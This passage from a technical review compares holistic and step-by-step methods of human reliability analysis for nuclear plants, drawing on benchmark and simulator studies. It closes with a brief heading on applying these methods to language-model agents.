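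The NRC ranks ATHEANA among the most thorough methods for working out the context, but also finds that the search for misleading scenarios can take a great deal of time and that the method had few documented applications in 2006. Among holistic methods, HEART and SPAR-H take less work than THERP, but ATHEANA doesn't, and Chandler and colleagues rate SLIM as needing more resources than THERP because it requires a panel of experts.

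### Why defenders rate the whole action

Defenders of holistic estimates argue that people act to reach goals. A crew carrying out the switchover moves valves to keep water flowing to the reactor. If the crew has diagnosed the situation correctly and intends to do the right thing, it will probably notice a missed valve, because the flow won't be what it expects, and go back to it. Since such a crew rarely leaves out part of a well-practised action for long, they argue, adding up a probability of omission for every valve overstates the risk. The analyst should instead concentrate on whether the crew will form the right intention.

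The argument depends on feedback. Operators who watch a flow meter while they open valves get it continuously. But a technician who leaves a standby valve closed after maintenance may get no sign of it until an accident months later, and the shunter at the fuel depot learns of his mistake only after the loading arm is damaged. In HEART, poor feedback can multiply the HEP by up to 4, and the lack of an obvious way to reverse an action can multiply it by up to 8. A THERP analyst can also represent feedback, as a recovery branch after each error, but then needs a probability for every branch. The goal-directed view is therefore most persuasive for control-room work with good instruments and least persuasive for maintenance.

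A related argument is that diagnosis accounts for most of the risk, so estimating the later steps precisely adds little. SPAR-H assumes this by setting its generic failure rate for diagnosis at ten times the rate for action. In the example above, diagnosis contributed 0.05 of the 0.052, and doubling the action rate would have raised the total only to 0.054. However, the ratio is not independent evidence for the argument. According to the NRC, SPAR-H apparently derived its rates from reviews of event statistics and comparisons with other methods, and the basis for the final values was not always clear.

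THERP unintentionally gives some support to the holistic side. Its analysts rate diagnosis as a whole, reading a single probability off a curve according to how much time the crew has and adjusting it for a few other factors. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on time. The NRC calls the curve an over-simplification when analysts use it by itself, because it leaves out other important influences and doesn't help explain why the crew might get the diagnosis wrong. If diagnosis needs a holistic estimate anyway, it makes sense to base it on more of the context than the time available.

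Defenders also point out that the failure probability of a whole action covers, by definition, every way of failing, including errors that would have no branch on an event tree. An estimate based on a count of failed attempts includes these unexpected errors, but an estimate from experts includes them only as far as the experts have imagined them or allowed for surprises. Chandler and colleagues find that neither HEART nor SLIM has an explicit procedure for identifying errors, and the NRC adds that SLIM's documents mention errors of commission without explaining how to deal with them. ATHEANA does provide such guidance, but its advantage comes from deliberately searching for misleading situations, which an analyst could also do before drawing an event tree.

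The strongest reason to start from the context is that it affects all the steps together. This matters in the earlier example of the faulty level meter if a second operator checks the first. The checker misses one failure in ten when the meter works, but nine in ten when it is faulty, because the checker sees the same false reading. Averaged over all leaks, the crew fails with probability 0.006 and the checker misses 10.8% of failures. Multiplying these averages gives an uncorrected failure probability of about 0.0006. Calculating the probability for each context and adding the results gives 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.0046, which is about seven times as high.

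A THERP analyst could reach a similar answer by assigning dependence between operator and checker. In this example the checker misses 77% of the actual failures, which lies between high and complete dependence. But the analyst would have to know about the faulty meter to choose the right level, and it would then be more natural to model the meter directly. The example doesn't require a holistic estimate, however, because the calculation splits both the context and the task, and its accuracy depends on having identified the faulty meter.

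### Calibration, auditing and repairs

SLIM can only produce an HEP if the judges already know the HEPs of some similar tasks. The NRC finds that plant risk models contain few such tasks, so analysts usually take the calibration values from expert judgment or from another HRA method. If they take them from THERP, the holistic estimate depends on a step-by-step one. Any error in a calibration value also carries into the estimate. In the switchover example, if the safer of the two known tasks had an HEP of 0.001 instead of 0.0001, the estimate would rise from 0.001 to 0.0032. In its review of FLIM, a close variant of SLIM that several US plants used, the NRC also notes that the calculated uncertainty tends to be smaller than the uncertainty of the calibration values.

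Analysts using HEART and SPAR-H don't have to do this search because the methods' designers have already fixed the basic values, but the designers faced the same problem. The NRC describes the data behind THERP, too, as largely its authors' judgment. *Procedures for using expert judgment to estimate human-error probabilities*, an early study for nuclear plants, justified using judgment because data for the HEPs did not exist. THERP's single-step figures are at least easier to check against observation.

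Where records of the whole action exist, they are better than any of these methods. In the Energy Institute's example, the depot had two incidents in five years, with at least 750 shunting movements a year. That is about 0.0005 per movement, far below HEART's 0.014. The example is an illustration, so it doesn't show how accurate HEART is in general, but the guidance sensibly concludes that the manager could have used the depot's records and skipped the analysis.

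The formulas for combining factors also give unreasonable results in extreme cases. SLIM adds weighted ratings, so good conditions can cancel out a disastrous one. Suppose training has a weight of 0.3 and the crew has none, while everything else is perfect. The index is 0.7, and the calibration used above gives an HEP of 0.0001, which is far too low if the task needs training. The NRC suggests that analysts may have to override the formula in such cases and assume that the crew will fail. HEART multiplies its factors, so a severe condition keeps its full effect, but the product can exceed 1. A task with a basic HEP of 0.26 and the full effect of time shortage would have a calculated probability of 2.86.

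Critics object that outsiders cannot audit expert ratings. The NRC agrees that the origin of an ATHEANA estimate may be hard to trace or reproduce, and that even a careful study may produce different results with a different team. It leaves open whether ATHEANA is any worse than other methods, all of which involve some subjective judgment. The facilitator Jain describes asks for evidence first, which partly answers the objection because the group can record the evidence and a reviewer can challenge it.

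The objection needs a different answer for HEART and SLIM, because anyone can repeat their arithmetic. Chien, Dykes and colleagues set up the analysis in *Quantification of Human Error Rates Using a SLIM-Based Approach* so that others could examine its assumptions and calculations. The ratings remain hard to check. In the railcar example, the analyst set the proportion for lack of time at 0.5 without explaining why. The Energy Institute questions this value in its commentary because the shunter has no chance to correct the error before it does damage. Setting the proportion at 1 would raise the multiplier from 6 to 11 and nearly double the HEP. A reviewer can see this at once, but no observation would show that the right value was 0.5 rather than 0.7.

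An engineer can tell what to fix from a whole-task method that rates each condition in the context separately, though not from an HEP that experts state directly. HEART lists a remedy for each condition, and *SLIM‐MAUD* (Embrey, 1986) describes using the method to make design recommendations. The depot was considering a camera in the shunter's cab. If the camera cut the proportion for the communication condition from 0.8 to 0.1, the condition's multiplier would fall from 4.6 to 1.45 and the HEP would drop by about two-thirds. The Energy Institute considers HEART, and especially SLIM, better than THERP for comparing improvements this way.

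Such an analysis identifies the condition that needs improving, but not the step where that condition causes failures. The Energy Institute points out that a single HEART estimate for a long task doesn't let analysts compare the different failures within it. An analyst might learn that better procedures would halve the failure rate without learning which instruction to rewrite.

Some repairs don't change the working conditions. The depot could install an interlock that prevents the railcars from moving while an arm is in place. The interlock would hold the railcars even if the shunter misunderstood the radio message, but it would not make him any less likely to misunderstand it. To estimate the benefit, the analyst has to treat the shunter's mistake and the interlock's failure as separate events and find the probability that both happen.

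## Does the size of the pieces change the answer?

An analyst can treat opening a pair of valves as one step, or treat finding each control, checking its label and turning it as separate steps. In principle, the choice doesn't change the estimated probability of failure, provided that smaller steps get correspondingly smaller error probabilities. Suppose an operator completes a step with probability 0.99, and the analyst splits it into finding the control and turning it. By the chain rule, the probability of finding the control times the probability of turning it correctly once found must still equal 0.99.

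In practice, analysts look up or judge the probability of failure for each piece separately instead of deriving it from the probability for the whole task, so the results need not agree. The best-known evidence that they often disagree comes from a benchmark exercise that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in the 1980s, which HRA specialists call the Ispra study after the Italian town where the centre is located.

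### The Ispra benchmark

Poucet (1988), in *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*, reports that fifteen teams from eleven countries analysed work on the systems that feed water to the steam generators of a German pressurized water reactor. Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008), in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, describe two tasks. In one, staff carried out routine tests and maintenance from written procedures. In the other, operators had to diagnose and respond to a loss of outside power.

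The teams analysed the routine task in three phases. In the first, every team received the same procedures, panel descriptions, staffing details and video of the work. Each team then chose its own failure events, methods and data. The results were almost impossible to compare because the teams had divided the work differently or concentrated on different subtasks.

For the second phase, the coordinators fixed two human failure events (HFEs): failing to detect that a check valve had failed, and leaving venting valves open after the test. They also removed differences in the teams' background assumptions and told the teams to use mainly THERP and SLIM. The estimates still varied widely. According to Boring and Joe, differences in how the teams decomposed the events contributed significantly to this variation, and some teams that divided the events more finely got lower human error probabilities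 (HEPs). The benchmark report described these HEPs as unrealistically low because the finer analyses had not properly accounted for dependence.

In the third phase, the coordinators narrowed the analysis to one event, the failure to detect that a side port on the check valve had not closed. They supplied the breakdown into tasks and a common event tree, so the teams only had to fill in the probabilities. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Boring (2014) concludes that this resolved much of the variability between analysts. In their 2008 review, Boring and colleagues put more weight on the considerable differences that remained. Teams using THERP sometimes used different tables, and often picked different entries from the same table. The common breakdown therefore removed disagreement about how to divide the task, but the teams still disagreed about which probability to assign to each piece.

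The teams did not have to use a common breakdown for the diagnosis task, in which the crew had 40 minutes before the water in the steam generators would fall to a critical level. The teams again divided the task differently and produced considerably different HEPs.

The benchmark can't show which level of detail was right, because the organisers didn't check the estimates against data on how often people actually fail at these tasks. They also compared single figures without uncertainty ranges, so some estimates may have been compatible. The teams chose their own level of detail in the second phase, so those that divided the tasks into smaller steps may also have differed in other ways, such as how much credit they gave for recovery.

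Poucet also found that the fine-grained analyses tended to overlook the most important errors in a task. The 2008 review suggests that so much detail may have made the significant actions harder to see. Leaving out an error also lowers the estimate of failure, and correcting for dependence would not add the missing error back.

### How finer division lowers an estimate

The events in the second phase show how neglecting dependence could have this effect. A venting valve stays open only if someone forgets to close it and every later check misses the mistake. An analyst who studies the procedure more closely may find more checks, and for each one the analyst multiplies the failure probability by another number below 1.

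In this invented example, an operator forgets the valve one time in 20, and each later check, taken alone, misses one error in 10. The table compares independent checks with checks that have THERP's high level of dependence on earlier errors.

| Checks in the analysis | Valve left open, checks independent | Valve left open, high dependence |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Two | 0.0005 | 0.015 |
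| Three | 0.00005 | 0.0083 |

If the checks are independent, each added check divides the probability of failure by ten, but under high dependence each one reduces it by less than half. An analyst who assumes independence and splits one look at the panel into two checks therefore lowers the estimate tenfold, even though nothing at the plant has changed.

The same thing can happen between the HFEs in a plant model. When core damage requires three HFEs, each with an HEP of 0.001, the probability that all three occur is 1 in a billion if they are independent, and about 1 in 4,000 if the second and third have high dependence.

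The low figure may also hide the mistake. Software that solves these models discards combinations of failures whose probability falls below a cutoff. Grobbelaar, Hirt and colleagues explain in *Human Reliability Dependency Analysis and Model Integration Process* that analysts must therefore account for dependence before the software applies the cutoff. Analysts first set the HEPs to high values to keep the combinations in the model, which becomes a formidable job when the model has more than 100 HFEs that follow the start of an accident.

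### How finer division raises an estimate

When a task requires every step to succeed, each added step is another chance to fail. Developers of simulation-based HRA face this problem because their programs estimate an HEP for each decision or manual action. Boring and Joe warn that a formula for combining such small pieces can inflate the total if it doesn't allow for their size.

The average HEPs in the table come from a simulated blackout that Boring and colleagues published in 2018. Their program gave each procedure step a basic HEP according to the type of action, then adjusted it with SPAR-H's performance-shaping factors as conditions in the simulated plant changed. The first HFE was a failure to prepare the plant for shutdown after the loss of outside power, and the second was a failure to start backup power after the loss of the diesel generators. The other two rows of the table are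 calculated from the averages, assuming each event has exactly 25 steps.

| | Loss of outside power | Loss of diesel generators |
|---|---|---|
| Average HEP of a step | 0.00277 | 0.00407 |
| Expected number of errors in 25 steps | 0.069 | 0.10 |
| Probability of at least one error, if errors are independent | 6.7% | 9.7% |

The average error probability describes one typical step, so it would be the same for a procedure with 5 steps or 500. The expected number of errors grows with the length of the procedure, and calculating it doesn't require the errors to be independent. The probability of at least one error depends on whether errors are independent, because if they tend to occur together, the same number of errors affects fewer attempts.

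These figures may differ from the HEP of the HFE, which also depends on which errors would leave the plant unprepared and how many the crew would correct. If only three of the 25 steps matter, errors are independent and the crew corrects none of them, the HFE has a probability of about 0.8%. If all 25 matter but the crew independently corrects nine errors in ten, the probability is about 0.7%.

A simple test of a formula is to split every step in two. Since the work hasn't changed, the estimate for the HFE shouldn't either. If the analyst correctly reduces the HEP of each half-step to about 0.00139, the chain rule still gives 6.7%, but the average falls by half. If the analyst keeps the original 0.00277 for each half-step, the average stays the same and the chain rule gives 13%. So the average fails the test even with correct inputs, while the chain rule passes only if the analyst scales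 the HEPs to the size of the pieces.

SPAR-H makes this scaling difficult because its generic rates were meant for whole human failure events. In *Simulated Human Error Probability and Its Application to Dynamic Human Failure Events*, Herberger and Boring (2016) examined the effect of applying the method to smaller tasks. They simulated groups of three generic tasks, drawing the level of each performance-shaping factor at random 5,000 times per task. To get one human error probability for the group, they combined the three multipliers for each factor by taking the highest, the median, the average or the product, and these four methods gave very different probabilities from the same data.

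One of their examples has stress multipliers of 5, 1 and 5 for the three tasks. The highest and the median are both 5, the average is 3.7 and the product is 25. If stress were the only factor, SPAR-H's generic failure rate of 0.001 for actions would become 0.005, 0.0037 or 0.025. Applying the method to each task separately and combining the results by the chain rule gives 0.011. The product is too high because it multiplies the effect of stress in one task by its effect in another.

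Herberger and Boring found that the median gave results closest to those for the individual tasks. Closeness to those results is a doubtful standard for an HFE that occurs if any of the three tasks fails, because the HFE should normally be more probable than the failure of a single task. They have better support for their more general conclusion that SPAR-H's calculation breaks down unless analysts carefully control the level at which they apply it.

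Corrections for dependence can inflate the total further, as the 2018 blackout study also reports. A likely reason is that analysts apply THERP's equations to steps that follow a success. Under low dependence, a step with an HEP of 0.00277 has a 5.3% probability of failure only if an earlier step has failed. An analyst who used 5.3% for all 24 steps after the first would conclude that the crew fails 73% of the time. After a success, positive dependence makes the next error slightly less likely than average, so the correction should lower the total for a task that needs every step to succeed.

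In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Boring notes that recent guidance on SPAR-H recommends leaving out dependence corrections in many cases, because they can make the human error probabilities too high. Leaving them out is a cautious simplification when every action in a series is required, but it would bring back the problem of the Ispra benchmark when a second action is supposed to make up for failure of the first.

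### When the two effects meet

Boring describes both effects in terms of fault trees. If an analyst enters ungrouped tasks as separate HFEs, the overall HEP falls where an AND gate joins them and rises where an OR gate does. An AND gate requires all of the failures to happen, as with an error and the checks that miss it, while an OR gate requires only one, as with a series of required steps.

Most real tasks contain both steps that can go wrong and checks that can catch the errors. Suppose an analyst treats the switchover to recirculation, the valve changes described earlier, as one action with an HEP of 0.01, followed by one recheck that misses a tenth of errors. The probability that the crew leaves an error uncorrected is then 0.001. A second analyst divides the action into five steps, gives each an HEP of 0.01 and assumes they are independent, which raises the probability of an initial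 error to 0.049. This analyst also splits the recheck into two independent checks that each miss a tenth of errors, so the probability of an uncorrected error is 0.00049, about half the first estimate.

The two analysts' totals look close, even though their estimates differ by a factor of five for the initial errors and by a factor of ten for the checks. If the second analyst had treated the recheck as a single step, the total would have been 0.0049, about five times the first analyst's. Similar totals from a coarse and a fine analysis are therefore weak evidence that either is right. It is more informative to compare the two analyses on the probability of an initial error and, separately, on the probability of missing it.

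### How dependence moved between failure events

Boring and Joe describe a THERP rule under which a human failure event (HFE) ends where dependence between subtasks ends. By this rule, if two HFEs depend strongly on each other, the analyst has drawn the boundary between them in the wrong place.

The term "human failure event" (HFE) didn't exist when THERP was written, so the rule couldn't have been put in those terms. *The Human Failure event* (Paglioni, Mortenson and Groth, 2022) traces the term to the work that led to ATHEANA, some twenty years after THERP. ATHEANA's developers wanted a name for the effect of human error on the plant, as distinct from the error itself. Once analysts defined events by their effects on equipment, related actions could be split into separate events. For example, a crew that misreads the situation might fail to start one system and then its backup, and a plant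 model would normally count these as two HFEs.

Analysts then used THERP's equations to connect such events, which Boring and Joe call a misapplication. They are right that it departs from the original method, but it is not a mathematical mistake. An analyst who multiplies the probabilities of related failures needs conditional probabilities, whether those failures are subtask errors or HFEs. Treating the failure to start the backup as independent would be worse than using THERP's equations.

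A better objection is that Swain and Guttmann chose the weights in the equations by judgment, for subtasks within a task, whereas two HFEs may be hours apart and involve different equipment. Another is that an analyst who looks for dependence only between HFEs can miss it within them. If the analyst calculates a single HFE's HEP from an operator's error and a supervisor's failure to catch it, treating the two as independent makes that HEP too low even before the analyst corrects for dependence between events.

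### Where an event should begin and end

In *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Definitions of Human Failure Events in Human Reliability Analysis*, Boring (2014) calls an analysis top-down if it starts from the equipment and bottom-up if it starts from the tasks people perform. Nuclear analysts mostly work top-down, while petroleum analysts are more likely to work bottom-up.

Ideally, the top-down and bottom-up approaches would identify the same human failure events. Boring instead depicts the results as two overlapping circles, with some events that only one approach finds, and notes that nobody had carefully studied the overlap. A top-down analyst starts with a broad event and must decide how far to break it down, while a bottom-up analyst starts with many small errors and must decide how to group them.

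The choice also affects which errors are counted. Boring and Joe cite a review of US nuclear operating events that identified 270 human errors. Latent errors, such as design mistakes and failures to correct known problems, were four times as common as errors with an immediate effect. Boring and Joe doubt that a traditional top-down analysis would find many of these latent errors. If the analysis omits them, dividing the remaining work more or less finely won't correct the estimate.

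The standards give analysts little guidance on when to stop dividing a task. According to Boring and Joe, the 2009 American standard for plant risk assessment defines an HFE but recommends no level of decomposition. SHARP1, an industry procedure for including human actions in plant models, has analysts break down subtasks but leaves unclear whether to estimate HEPs for subtasks, groups of subtasks or the whole interaction. The NRC's good-practice guidance is more specific. It ties the size of an HFE to the amount of equipment affected and advises keeping actions separate if grouping them would hide later dependence.

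Databases of human performance also need a rule for what counts as one record. Analysts for the HERA database and its successor SACADA ask whether part of an event involves different people, goals, equipment or consequences. Boring and Joe consider these questions useful for defining HFEs, although the databases are designed to record more detail than a plant model needs.

Paglioni and colleagues object that analysts still use "human failure event" (HFE) for anything from one failed task to the failure of a whole operation. In IDHEAS, for example, an HFE covers a network of tasks, yet failing any one critical task is enough to cause it. They ask whether a misread instrument should count as an HFE if the crew still reaches the right diagnosis. They would reserve the term for the failure of an overall objective, which would exclude a misreading that the crew corrects in time. This would make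 the top level of the analysis more consistent, but they acknowledge that how to divide the objective into tasks is still somewhat open.

Boring's seven-step guideline in *One Size Does Not Fit All* uses smaller pieces to find errors than to estimate their probability. The analyst first divides the work only far enough to identify specific errors. After discarding errors that couldn't affect safety, the analyst groups all tasks connected with the same hardware failure or safety outcome into one HFE and estimates a single HEP for it.

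This is a sensible compromise, because the analyst keeps the detail needed to find errors without multiplying dozens of uncertain numbers. But the guideline uses SPAR-H as its example for the last step, and SPAR-H's generic action rate is the same for three required valve movements as for thirty. The analyst could raise the estimate for thirty by rating the work as more complex, but SPAR-H has no rule for how much the extra 27 movements should raise it.

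## How the two styles did against observed failures

The Ispra teams could compare their estimates only with one another. Other researchers have compared estimates with observed failures, some using recorded error rates and others watching crews in a simulator.

### Tasks with known error rates

In *The validation of three Human Reliability Quantification techniques* (1997), Kirwan, Kennedy and colleagues asked 30 practising assessors to estimate the human error probabilities (HEPs) of 30 tasks whose real error rates were on record. Ten assessors used THERP, ten used HEART, and ten used JHEDI, a quicker method written for the British nuclear fuel industry.

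Estimates from 23 of the 30 assessors correlated significantly with the real human error probabilities. Across all three methods, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the real value and 38% within a factor of three. Imprecise estimates were more often too high than too low.

A factor of ten is a generous margin. If a task fails once in 100 attempts, any estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 counts as a hit. An assessor who wrote 0.01 for every task would score 100% if all the real HEPs lay in that range. The correlations are better evidence that the methods work, because they measure whether the estimates distinguish hard tasks from easy ones.

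These percentages pool the three methods, so they don't favour either style. They also come from tasks that people perform often enough for someone to count the errors. THERP's tables mostly describe work like that, whereas ATHEANA's developers were worried about rare, misleading accidents.

### Crews in the Halden simulator

The largest comparison, summarised in 2014 in the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, included misleading accidents. Fourteen licensed crews worked through accidents in a full-scope reactor simulator at Halden in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts produced fourteen sets of predictions, and the group that reviewed the predictions saw the crews' results only after its review. Earlier benchmarks had mostly compared methods with each other, and *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* calls the comparison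 with data the most notable difference.

In one accident, a steam generator tube breaks and reactor coolant leaks through it. The crew has to find and isolate the damaged generator, cool the reactor and lower its pressure. In the other, the steam generators lose their water supply. If the crew can't restore it, they have to "bleed and feed", which means letting hot coolant out through relief valves while pumps inject fresh water. Each accident had a basic version and a complex one with faulty instruments. The table gives the results for seven of the fifteen human failure events (HFEs).

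| What the crew had to do | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Respond to a leaking relief valve, which they first had to diagnose | All |
| Find and isolate the damaged steam generator, with radiation readings missing | 7 of 14 |
| Start bleed and feed before the steam generators ran dry, with two of three level readings faulty | 7 of 10 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure quickly, complex version | 2 of 14 |
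| Lower the reactor's pressure quickly, basic version | 1 of 14 |
| Start bleed and feed before the steam generators ran dry, basic version | 0 of 10 |
| Start bleed and feed before core damage, after missing the earlier deadline | 0 of 7 |

Many teams' estimates for the hardest events were too low. Two teams used ASEP, Swain's simplified version of THERP. One of them gave the leaking relief valve an HEP of 0.025, although every crew failed. The other, which used THERP's tables for most actions, gave an HEP of 0.02 for isolating the damaged generator with missing readings. If that were the true probability, the chance of seven or more failures among 14 crews would be about four in a billion.

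Both teams had assumed that a crew needs no further diagnosis once it has entered the right procedure. They added nothing for the chance that the crew would misread the situation while following it, and the NRC traces much of the error in their estimates to this omission. In fact, the crews kept interpreting readings and making decisions throughout. In the feedwater accident, some were so absorbed in restoring the water supply that they never questioned the faulty level readings. This supports the objection that an event tree can't include errors its author hasn't thought of. However, SPAR-H analysts can leave out diagnosis just as easily, and they did so for some events.

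For the easier events, almost any estimate fits the data. After no failures in 14 attempts, the 90% range for the true HEP runs from 0.0001 to 0.13. A crew that fails once in 100 attempts would get through 14 attempts without failing 87% of the time, and one that fails once in 1,000 would do so 99% of the time. So the study could detect a large underestimate but could hardly tell two low estimates apart, and most HEPs in a plant model are low.

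Because there were so few crews, the organisers also ranked the events by difficulty, using the hesitation, delay and confusion they had observed as well as the failures. They then checked whether each team's HEPs followed the same order. Taken together, the predictions mostly did, but many individual teams got the order wrong, and some teams' HEPs for very easy and very hard events differed by less than a factor of ten.

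The teams' estimates also differed from one another, by up to a factor of 100 in the tube accident and by a factor of ten or slightly more in the feedwater accident, even excluding the highest and lowest estimate for each event. No method was consistently high or low. HEART's estimates were among the best for the tube accident but not for the feedwater accident. The ATHEANA team's numerical estimates were poor at first but very good in the second round, after the team adjusted its analysis to what it had learned about the Halden crews. That improvement is better evidence for the value of feedback than for any particular way of dividing a task.

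The NRC gave more weight to whether the teams had predicted the reasons for failure. Teams that used narrative methods, such as ATHEANA or the French MERMOS, to describe how a crew might go wrong often anticipated what the crews did in the harder events. Yet their HEPs were not reliably better. MERMOS had some of the best descriptions, but its HEPs separated hard events from easy ones less than one would expect from those descriptions. Methods built on performance-shaping factors tended to be better for analyzing how crews carry out actions, and the narrative methods for analyzing how crews assess situations and make decisions.

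Seven crews failed to start bleed and feed before the steam generators ran dry, which allowed a direct test of THERP's dependence equations. All seven started it before the core would have been damaged. Most analysis teams had used a model based on THERP's equations, and their estimates of failure were too high. According to the NRC, the crews by then had more time, the level readings had gone suspiciously flat, and trying to restore the water supply was now pointless.

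The seven successes are strong evidence against high or complete dependence between these two actions, but not against the lower levels. Under the equations, high dependence means each crew would fail at least half the time, so all seven would succeed less than 1% of the time. They would all succeed up to 34% of the time at the moderate level and up to 70% at the low level. The result also casts doubt on rules that set the level by whether the same crew acts in the same place, because a change in the plant was what helped these crews.

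None of this tests THERP as published. The teams that used its tables did so mainly to estimate failures in carrying out actions, and they estimated failures in diagnosis some other way or not at all. A Finnish and Swedish team used Enhanced Bayesian THERP, which ranked the tube-accident events well. Despite its name, this method combines a curve for the time available with five performance-shaping factors and doesn't multiply probabilities for subtasks.

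### Several teams using the same method

With one exception, each method at Halden had only one team, so a poor result could be due to the method or the team. In a follow-up at an American plant, most methods had two teams. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) gives the full assessment, and *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) summarises the results.

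Four crews took part. Nine teams of analysts made predictions and, unlike the Halden teams, could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the trainers. All four crews failed the hardest event, in a scenario where the plant lost cooling water for its equipment and for the seals of the reactor coolant pumps. Three of the four failed another event, in a scenario that combined a loss of feedwater with a broken tube. No crew failed either of the other two events that had data.

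Most teams ranked the four events correctly, though some confused the order of the two hardest. For most events, teams using the same method gave estimates within about a factor of ten of each other. Liao and colleagues suggest that this was better than they would have expected from the Halden results, and offer several possible reasons: some analysts had taken part in both studies, the analysts may have understood American crews better, and the plant visits may have helped.

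A tenfold difference between two teams using the same method on the same event at the same plant is still large. It is as wide as the margin within which Kirwan and colleagues counted an estimate as accurate. If changing the analysts can move an estimate that far, we can learn little about either method from a similar gap between a THERP estimate and a HEART estimate.

Neither style consistently had more agreement, either. ATHEANA, a holistic method, was among the more consistent, along with ASEP and a method that combines two approaches. That method uses decision trees and a time curve for diagnosis, and THERP for carrying out the response. SPAR-H was less consistent, although it also rates whole events and has much simpler arithmetic. With only two teams for each of these methods, the ordering could easily be due to chance.

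Most methods give analysts little guidance on how to decompose a task, and Liao and colleagues name the resulting differences as one source of disagreement. Teams that grouped tasks differently also modelled dependence differently. But the analysts disagreed about much else, including how much time the crew had, whether to give credit for recovery, and how bad a given condition was. An error about timing alone can outweigh the rest of an analysis. At Halden, a French team using the PANAME method estimated failure probabilities of 1 in the complex feedwater accident, mostly because it had misjudged the time available for diagnosis.

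Many teams again underestimated the hardest event. Some hadn't studied the scenario closely enough, and others had relied on assumptions drawn from their interviews with plant staff. The second problem is a particular concern for holistic methods, which depend on the expertise of operators and trainers. Liao and colleagues recommend talking through the scenario with staff in detail instead of asking whether operators would take a certain action. In effect, they advise analysts to go through the steps even if they plan to make a single estimate for the whole task.

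Every team agreed on which event was easiest, but some gave it much lower HEPs than others, which suggests that analysts don't agree on how often a competent crew fails in good conditions. Three crews attempted the task in the simulator and all succeeded, but three attempts are too few to show which estimates were closer.

### How people judge parts and wholes

Psychologists have isolated some of these effects by changing only how they present a problem. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw the diagram without three of its named branches. Based on the first group's answers, the second group should have attributed about 47% of failures to "all other problems",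 but they attributed 14%. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake.

A THERP analyst who starts from an incomplete list of errors is in much the same position as the second group. Adding a small allowance for errors not on the tree won't help much if people can't tell how much is missing. An expert panel rating the whole task could make the same mistake if its description of the scenario leaves something out.

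Breaking up an event can also raise its judged probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked students how likely it was that a death in the United States was from natural causes. The average answer was 58%. When the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the average answer was 32%, and the parts added up to 53%.

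More than nine in ten American deaths have natural causes, so dividing the event, which raised both estimates, improved the first and made the second worse. If analysts respond as the students did, dividing "the crew fails" into several alternative reasons for failure will raise the total whether or not it was too low. That could correct the underestimates for the hardest events at Halden, but it could also inflate the HEP of a routine action. At Ispra, by contrast, some of the finer analyses gave lower HEPs.

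Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, worked out mathematically when an estimate built from parts has less random error, as opposed to bias, than a direct one. In their model, the judge estimates the probability of the event under each of several background conditions, then averages the answers according to how likely the conditions are. Some of the random errors cancel out in the average. The advantage shrinks if the parts are harder to judge than the whole, or if the judge makes the same mistake in all of them.

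Their model has the same form as ATHEANA's formula for combining contexts, so it supports dividing the context more directly than it supports dividing the task. But the same reasoning also applies to steps. Suppose a task has ten steps with equal, small HEPs, and each estimate is typically off by 50%. If the errors are independent, the total is typically off by only about 16%, because the high and low estimates partly offset each other. But if all ten estimates come from a table that is 50% too high, the total is also 50% too high.

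Estimation errors accumulate when the analyst multiplies failure probabilities instead of adding them. Suppose an analyst estimates the probability of an initial error and the probabilities that each of two checks will miss it. If each estimate is typically off by a factor of three, again independently, the product is typically off by a factor of nearly seven. An analyst who could judge the whole sequence to within a factor of five would do better to judge it directly. So considering only random error, decomposition helps more with a long series of required actions than with a chain of safeguards.

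### Isolating the effect of decomposition

None of the comparisons with observed failures isolates the effect of decomposition. THERP and HEART analyses differ in their basic error rates, the conditions considered and the people who carry them out, and any of these differences could explain why one does better. In its 2006 evaluation, the NRC had already named differing assumptions between methods and inconsistent practice among analysts as frequent criticisms of HRA.

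The Halden organisers also defined the HFEs very precisely. Boring and colleagues point out that this made the teams' analyses easier to compare, because it kept the teams from analysing different tasks. But it meant that nobody tested the effect of varying the events' size. Teams could still divide an event as they liked, and the NRC found that several methods lacked guidance on choosing pieces that suit the method's basic error rates.

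The closest thing to a controlled comparison at Halden came from two teams that changed their approach between accidents. The first ASEP team left out diagnosis in the tube accident and underestimated the hardest events, then included it in the feedwater accident and did better. A team using decision trees and THERP also left diagnosis out of several tube-accident events. For the feedwater accident, it estimated diagnosis in two ways and added the results, which counted much of the same failure twice and made its HEPs too high. These comparisons are weak because the accidents were different and the teams had seen the first set of results before they analysed the second.

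Jacobsson (2004), in *Simplified HRA modelling compared to detailed modelling*, comes closer to varying only the level of detail. He discusses a detailed, decomposed model and a holistic one for the same kind of assessment, both using expert judgement, and asks whether the choice significantly changes the result. A plant operator has little reason to pay for detail that doesn't change the risk estimate. The assessment is a level 2 study, which follows an accident beyond core damage to the possible release of radioactive material. Such accidents are far too rare to provide a failure rate for checking either model, so both could be wrong even if they agree.

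The psychological experiments change only the level of detail, and for causes of death the right answer is known. They are limited because students judging mortality lack the error tables, simulators and time to think that analysts have.

A better test would randomly assign analysts to rate either the steps or the whole task, giving both groups the same information about conditions and error rates from the same source. It would include tasks that require every step to succeed and tasks with checks, because decomposition can push the estimate in opposite directions for the two kinds. The test would also have to count actual failures, which would take many attempts. If the true HEP were 0.01, observing ten failures would take about 1,000 attempts. Each of fourteen crews would have to face the same accident more than 70 times, and they would learn to expect it long before the end.

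## Step-by-step and whole-run estimates for language-model agents

Such a test was impractical with reactor crews because they would learn to expect the trap. An agent can face the same task 1,000 times without learning this, unless it keeps a memory of earlier attempts. Testers still build estimates from single steps, because some tasks are too long or expensive to repeat and because a count of failed runs doesn't show where the agent went wrong.

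### Compounding a step error rate

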